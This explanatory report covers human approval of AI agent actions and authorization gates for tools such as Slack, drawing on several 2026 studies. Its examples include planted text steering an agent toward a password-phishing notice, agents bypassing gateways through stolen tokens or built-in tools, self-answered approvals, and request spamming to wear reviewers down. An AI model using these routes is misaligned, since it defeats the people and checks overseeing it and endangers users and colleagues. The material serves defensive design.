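Reviewers with the most helpful screen still approved nearly a quarter of the malicious requests, even though reviewing was their only task and half the requests were attacks. A developer who meets one bad request in a long coding session has much less reason to be suspicious. This may partly explain why Anthropic's testers did so much worse, although the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

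In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked on tasks such as choosing a job candidate, using agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% noticed something odd. The share was 20.0% with a constant reminder and 25.0% with an alert that interrupted them when the agent's output looked suspicious. The study measured whether people noticed a problem, not whether they approved an action, but it suggests that even an interruption often fails to make people look closely.

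Researchers found similar behaviour long before AI agents. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2010 field experiment by Böhme and Köpsell in which people tended to accept consent dialogs that resembled familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app listed at installation. More encouragingly, Akhawe and Felt found in 2013 that the effectiveness of a browser warning depended strongly on its design.

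A company could measure its own reviewers in the same way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's normal output. A reviewer who misses them may need a break or more training. They also suggest watching for review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge employees' performance.

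A few canaries won't measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If a reviewer catches 10 out of 20, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The canaries also have to resemble the attacks the company is worried about, including both false claims about the release and strange requests for passwords.

### When the screen shows something else

Careful reading doesn't help if the screen misstates what is being approved. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, even though several people had to sign the transaction. The signers used a web page run by another company, Safe, and the thieves had tampered with that page's code. The page showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction the signers approved gave the thieves control of the wallet that held the money. The separate devices they signed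 with didn't show the transaction in a form they could easily check.

The signatures were valid, and the signers had approved what they saw on the page. The missing safeguard was "what you see is what you sign", the security principle that a signer must see exactly what the signature covers. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) explain that this safeguard fails whenever someone who benefits from a mismatch between what is shown and what is signed controls the display. An AI agent often controls the display, because many systems ask for approval in the agent's own chat or show a description that the agent wrote.

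The researchers propose that software outside the agent build the approval screen from the exact call it will execute. The agent can add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted. The software stores the call and runs that stored version after approval. This matters because the action could change after approval in four of the eight agent systems where the researchers could measure it.

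Researchers tested two approval screens on 15 language models acting as reviewers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the screen showed the agent's description of the action and 98% when the screen was built from the tool call. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it shows that the screen built from the call contains the necessary information, but not that people would use it.

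An accurate approval prompt can also fail to show what an action will do. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. Uninformative prompts like this contributed to 31 of the 290 reports about agents and files. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line.

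For the release summary, the screen should show the whole message, the channel and the full address behind every link. Slack can display a link as "release notes" while it leads somewhere else, so a reviewer who saw only the formatted message could miss a link to a phishing site.

### Asking less often

If people get tired of prompts, an agent could ask only before actions that are hard to undo or that affect other people. If the agent is confined to a sandbox, software can allow many other actions automatically. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* cites Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

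There is less evidence that people read the remaining prompts more carefully. In Yan's experiment, a second group saw only ten prompts because a model had handled eight harmless actions. They approved 46.1% of the seven unwanted actions, slightly more than the group that saw all 18. The session lasted only about 11 minutes, so it can't show what happens over a working day. Anthropic's results suggest that long sessions make people worse at catching dangerous commands, but its testers caught only about 17% of them even when they were fresh. Asking less often may prevent some of that decline but still leave people poor at catching dangerous commands.

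A third group in Yan's study wrote their own rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or publishing information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about unwanted actions, this group approved 66.8% of them, more than either of the other groups. They may have approved more because they felt that their rules already protected them, but the study can't establish this. Participants in all three groups felt highly in control, so that feeling was not a reliable sign that they were rejecting unwanted actions.

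People also refused some outward-facing actions more often than others. Of the 34 people who reviewed everything, only 7 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling, but 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport. An agent that posts release summaries would gain little from this approach, since every post affects other people and would still need approval.

Yan suggests, but didn't test, a short countdown during which the user can cancel a reversible action. A five-minute delay before posting would give an attentive user time to stop a false notice, but if nobody looked, the notice would go out. Deleting it later wouldn't help colleagues who had already read it.

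*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when necessary review its approval requests less closely. This could be reasonable if they catch problems another way, but only 20% of the developers in the study logged or audited what their agents did.

### Showing the destination and the changes first

A reviewer in a hurry should see the recipient, amount or web address before anything else. Hossain and colleagues' results offer some support for this, since reviewers approved fewer malicious requests when they saw the exact arguments. But each group had only 20 people, and the study didn't test the order of the information. We found no experiment that tests whether showing the destination or the changed parts first helps people catch bad requests from agents.

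An action can also be wrong when its destination is correct, as in the Copilot Cowork leak. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Planted text makes the agent copy the full invoice data into `report.csv` and ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, so the researchers' best approval screen adds a sentence explaining that the file came from the full data.

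That sentence may have helped, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with a log containing the same facts, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When reviewers had to connect several earlier steps to recognise an attack, they approved 7 of 30 malicious requests with either screen.

A similar line, such as "Written from release notes that Sam edited an hour ago," would be useful for the release summary because the reviewer could then ask Sam about a surprising claim. Highlighting what is new since the last release post might make an unusual link stand out, but a false claim would look much like the rest because most of a release summary is new each time.

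### A confirmation the agent can't give itself

If an agent can answer its own approval prompt, it can get approval without deceiving anyone. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from an earlier study in which an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both replies came from the person who had requested the reset, not from the agent's owner. The passkey tap or biometric check that Vuppala recommends should prevent this. In Biometric Update, he also advises keeping a record of what the user saw.

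There is good technical evidence that such a confirmation can stop an agent from forging or reusing an approval. In Kodathala and colleagues' system, a passkey on the user's phone signs each action. The system stopped every attempt to substitute or replay an action in scripted tests. Using the phone made no measurable difference compared with a trusted confirmation screen on the agent's own computer. A passkey signs data that it doesn't display, so by itself it wouldn't prevent a theft like Bybit's.

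We found no study that tests whether a passkey or biometric check makes people read more carefully. A completed check shows that someone was there, but they may have approved the request just to clear the prompt. An agent could exploit this by sending requests until the user gives in. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, this worked 45% to 60% of the time, even though their system limits how many requests an agent can make. Those figures depend on assumptions about how people tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also simulates reviewer fatigue and calls for a study of real reviewers to replace the simulation.

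## Who should make the check: the agent's software, a gateway or the service?

An approval protects people only if some software refuses tool calls that lack one. An *authorization gate* is software outside the model that allows or refuses each tool call before it runs. A company could build the gate into the agent's software, put it on a gateway between the agent and the chat service, or leave the check to the service.

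None of the three has both the user's request and control over every post to Slack. The agent's software has the request, but it may not control every route to Slack. Slack receives every post and its token, but not the request that led to the post. A gateway receives every call sent through it, but it needs a trusted source to supply the task.

Surapani and colleagues compare six places for the check, from a guard next to the model to the service itself, and recommend combining several layers. A check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to enforce a refusal. A check close to the resource is harder to bypass, but often has only the credential holder's identity to work with.

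### The false notice at each place

Suppose Priya asks for the release summary, and planted text makes the agent propose call (c), a notice telling everyone in #releases to re-verify their passwords.

| Where the check runs | What it could verify | What it would have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's software | Priya asked for a summary in #releases, and the call uses the right tool and channel | The release notes, and that the agent has no other route to Slack |
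| A gateway | The channel and the exact text, and whether they match an approval | Whoever supplied the task or the approval, and that every call comes through the gateway |
| Slack | The token is valid and permits posting in #releases | The company, to have checked the text |

None of the three can establish that the notice is false. But if Priya has to approve the exact words, any of them could in principle compare the message with what she approved. The main difference between them is then whether the agent can bypass that comparison.

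Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, argues against putting the check in the agent's software, because an attacker who takes over that software also takes over its permission system. This is most worrying for coding agents, which can run commands and may be able to edit their own settings. An agent that can only read a document and post a message has no obvious way to rewrite the code that checks its calls, even if the release notes it reads contain instructions to do so.

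A gateway needs a task description that the agent can't change. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design by Silverlock that the network company Cloudflare published, a person writes a template for each kind of task in advance. Each run gets the permissions in the template, minus anything the user isn't allowed to do, and the agent can't add to them while it works.

Silverlock's example is close to the release summary. A finance agent compares a payment report with two ledgers and posts a short summary in a chat channel. The agent can't post text directly. Ordinary software checks and stores the result, and the posting tool accepts only the result's ID and sends the stored result to one fixed channel. The result can contain a status and some totals but no free text, so planted text could make a total wrong but couldn't get a password notice posted. Here the gate enforces the restricted-fields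 remedy.

The design also removes permissions during a task. When the agent asks for protected data, the software closes the agent's routes to outside companies before the model receives the data. Silverlock reports no tests of the design and acknowledges that data could still leak if an attacker controlled the approved destination or the permitted fields were too broad.

### When the agent can get around the gate

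An agent that can read the Slack token can bypass a check on a separate gateway. If the token is in a file on the agent's machine and the agent can run commands, it can read the file and send the notice directly to Slack without going through the gateway. Slack will accept the notice because the token is valid.

Kodathala saw models bypass the gateway in two agent programs. Each program was connected to a gateway but kept its own built-in tools for running commands, editing files and opening web pages. The model used those tools to take the sensitive action without going through the gateway. This can happen without an attacker, because an agent may use whichever tool works.

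Kodathala gives three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

1. Turn off the built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's, and have a program check the settings.
2. Put the agent on a network where the gateway is the only way out.
3. Keep the credentials on the gateway. The agent refers to each one by name, and the gateway fills it in only after allowing the call.

The third is the strongest because an agent that gets around the gateway has no token to use. It still depends on the company finding every other copy of the token, because an agent could use one left in an old settings file.

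Silverlock's design ties the token to a secret key that the model never receives, so a copied token is useless by itself. It does this with DPoP, an OAuth extension that requires a fresh proof for each request. The proof covers only the type of request and the web address without its query string, so it doesn't cover the message. An honest summary and a false notice go to the same Slack address, so a proof made for one would also match the other. Silverlock therefore has the software freeze the complete request, check it, and send exactly what it checked.

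### Tying each call to a signed message

Kodathala's system, aiAuthZ, runs the gate on a separate machine and makes every tool call refer to something a verified user said. For the release summary, it would work like this:

1. Priya's software signs her request with a secret key. The signature covers her identity, the session, a hash of the request, a nonce and the time.
2. The gateway checks the signature, refuses a nonce it has already seen, and by default allows the time to be off by no more than five minutes.
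3. The gateway records the request as the session's active message. Nobody else can send messages in Priya's session.
4. When the agent proposes a tool call, it has to include the active message's ID.
5. The gateway looks up Priya's role and checks whether she may use that tool. It can also check file paths, web addresses, recipients, the size of what the agent writes, and how often it has used the tool.

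The agent has no credentials for the machine that stores the rules, so it can't read or change them. The gateway's decision doesn't involve a language model.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, adapted from a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead live agents. Each model ran each scenario five times, and a dangerous call in any of the five runs counted as a failure. The 14 models that completed all eight scenarios refused between 38% and 100% of them, and the most expensive model refused half. The gateway blocked every dangerous call from every model.

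Kodathala acknowledges that this follows from the test's setup, since the rules reserved the dangerous tools for an agent's owner and the test identified the caller as someone else. As in Hagverdiyev's experiment, though, the outcome didn't depend on the model. Each decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, which almost certainly excludes the time needed to reach another machine over a network.

| Further test | Result |
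|---|---|
| Nine cases from the same study | aiAuthZ blocked 9, argument rules without user identity blocked 4, and delegation tokens alone blocked 0 |
| AgentDojo's banking tasks, with two models | aiAuthZ blocked 7 calls that served the attacker, and one legitimate payment |
| A harmful instruction buried in a log of varying length, with five models | aiAuthZ blocked all 12 attempts |
| A model connected to a running gateway | aiAuthZ blocked all 4 attempts |

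The nine cases are the best evidence for signing messages. In the five that the argument rules missed, someone posed as the owner to use a tool the owner was allowed to use. The rules had no information about who was asking, so they could only permit both people or neither. However, Kodathala wrote simplified versions of the two rival designs for this comparison instead of running the original systems.

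The banking result provides little evidence about signatures, because the gateway blocked payments using a list of known payees. Neither model achieved the attacker's goal even without a defence, so the attack success rate was already zero. When there was no attack, the gateway reduced utility from 100% to 80% by refusing a legitimate payment to a new payee.

aiAuthZ wouldn't stop call (c). Priya really did ask for a post in #releases, so the call would refer to a valid message from a user with permission to post. The signature covers what Priya told the agent, not what the agent wrote. Kodathala says that the identity check is decisive only when the attacker and the active user are different people, such as a stranger in a shared channel who claims that the owner has approved something. When planted text acts through the user's own permissions, only the argument rules and rate limits apply.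 A list of permitted recipients could stop call (b), but the system doesn't judge the content of a message.

The gateway also holds the users' signing keys, so its operator could forge a request. To prove to an outsider what Priya had asked for, a company would need signatures that only she could make.

### Permissions that an agent gains during a task

Even a gate that controls every existing token can miss a new one. An agent may open an account, rent a server or start another agent, and each can come with its own permissions. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) argue that permission to obtain a resource shouldn't automatically include permission to use it.

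In one example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on a server that can only read data. The provider charges the right price, accepts a valid payment and delivers the server, but attaches an administrator's credential to it. A check on the purchase would miss the extra access because it doesn't examine what the provider delivered. Spending is also a poor measure of what an agent has gained. The agent might register several free workers when its limit is one, or get a refund for a service whose credential still works.

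Their design adds a second decision after delivery:

1. The gate approves the purchase and reserves the money.
2. The provider's response goes into a vault that the agent can't open.
3. Software checks with the provider to find out what the new resource can actually do.
4. The gate compares this with the task's limits, taking into account everything the agent already has.
5. If the combination is acceptable, the agent receives a reference to the resource, while the credential stays in the vault. The gate checks again each time the agent uses it.

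Step 4 could enforce a limit like Meta's Rule of Two, for example by letting an agent read private data or publish to the web, but not both.

In tests with five kinds of resource, the rules accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. The researchers also connected the system to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorized request to start a container. These tests were small and used cases chosen in advance, so they show that the rules work as designed but don't measure how often real agents gain too much access. The safety proofs assume that every new resource and every protected use goes through the gate, and that the provider's information is genuine.

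This would matter for the release summary if the agent could create a new Slack bot. The bot's token might work in channels that Priya never mentioned, and an agent holding it could post without going through the gateway. Keeping the token in a vault would prevent that bypass.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The newest version of the protocol went live on July 28, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) counts six changes to authorization and says none introduces a fundamentally new concept. The changes mostly clarify which organization issued a token and which server it is for.

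Model Context Protocol requires a server to reject tokens issued for a different server and forbids passing such tokens on. A server that posts to Slack therefore needs its own Slack token, separate from the one the agent's software uses to reach the server. This helps a company that wants a gate, because the agent never needs to hold the Slack token and the server can check each message before using the token to post it.

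This separation is weaker when the server runs on the same machine as the agent. Servers that communicate through standard input and output should take their credentials from the local environment rather than follow the protocol's OAuth rules. An agent that can run commands on that machine may be able to read those credentials.

The protocol also makes it easy for permissions to grow. When the agent's software requests a missing scope, it should normally include all the scopes it requested before. Silverlock would refuse any addition beyond the limits set at the start of the task.

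The rules for tools require servers to validate all inputs, control access and limit how often an agent can call a tool. They don't specify which channel or message is acceptable for a task. Silverlock points out that the protocol's authorization rules contain no policy for individual tools or their arguments, so the agent's software or the server has to supply one.

A server can have the agent's software copy chosen arguments, such as the channel, into a request's headers. According to Model Context Protocol, this lets a gateway process the request without opening its body. But a gateway that reads only a channel header can perform only channel authorization. To compare the message with an approval, it has to read the text too.

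The Model Context Protocol also has no standard way for a server to check that a person is still present. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls `delete_production_database` with a token its user approved three hours earlier. The server can use the protocol to request a missing scope, but not to request proof that the user signed in recently. RFC 9470, an existing OAuth standard, covers requests for recent sign-in, but the protocol hasn't adopted it.

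A server can still pause the call and send the user to a web page that the agent's software can't inspect. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, recommends using such a page to collect an approval tied to the user, the exact arguments and a fresh sign-in.

### Policy engines that check arguments

A gate can apply its own rules or send the details of each call to a *policy engine*, a program that returns "allow" or "refuse" according to written rules. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports on guidance from specialists at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the SANS Institute, a security training organization. The specialists think the most important design choice for securing agents is to refuse every tool call unless a rule allows it. They name two engines that can do this at scale, Cedar and Open Policy Agent. Hagverdiyev used Open Policy Agent in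 the replay experiment.

Work has begun on a common way to connect gates to policy engines. A February document from the OpenID Foundation (2026) describes how a gateway or server can have a policy engine check a tool call's parameters before the tool runs. For example, the engine could confirm that the channel is #releases, or that the message's hash matches the approved one.

Another option is to specify the permitted action in the token. McGuinness describes a design that extends the Model Context Protocol's rules so that each tool call needs a token narrowed to that action, using the structured permission requests of RFC 9396. Software also needs a way to find out which kinds of permission request a service supports, which RFC 9396 doesn't define. IETF's *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Remediation*, a draft standard since replaced by a newer draft, was meant to define one.

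The large cloud companies already offer coarser controls. According to Surapani and colleagues, AWS can restrict which groups of actions an agent may use, Google can give each tool its own credential, and Microsoft can limit an agent's access by role. But the credential doesn't record which task justifies a call, and the service may receive only the agent's identity.

### What the chat service would have to accept

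Slack is the only place every post has to pass through, so a check there would also stop an agent that had stolen a token. Slack would need to accept a signed approval with each message, have a record of which issuers the company trusts, and compare the approval with the text it was about to publish. It would also need to identify which tokens belong to agents, since people shouldn't need a signed approval to post their own messages.

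European banks already make a similar check when they match a customer's code to the amount and payee of a payment. Slack's documented posting errors cover the token, the channel and the format of the message, but none covers a missing or mismatched approval. A company can get much of the same protection by giving the Slack token only to a gateway. The gateway would refuse any message that didn't match an approval, and the agent couldn't bypass the gateway without the token.
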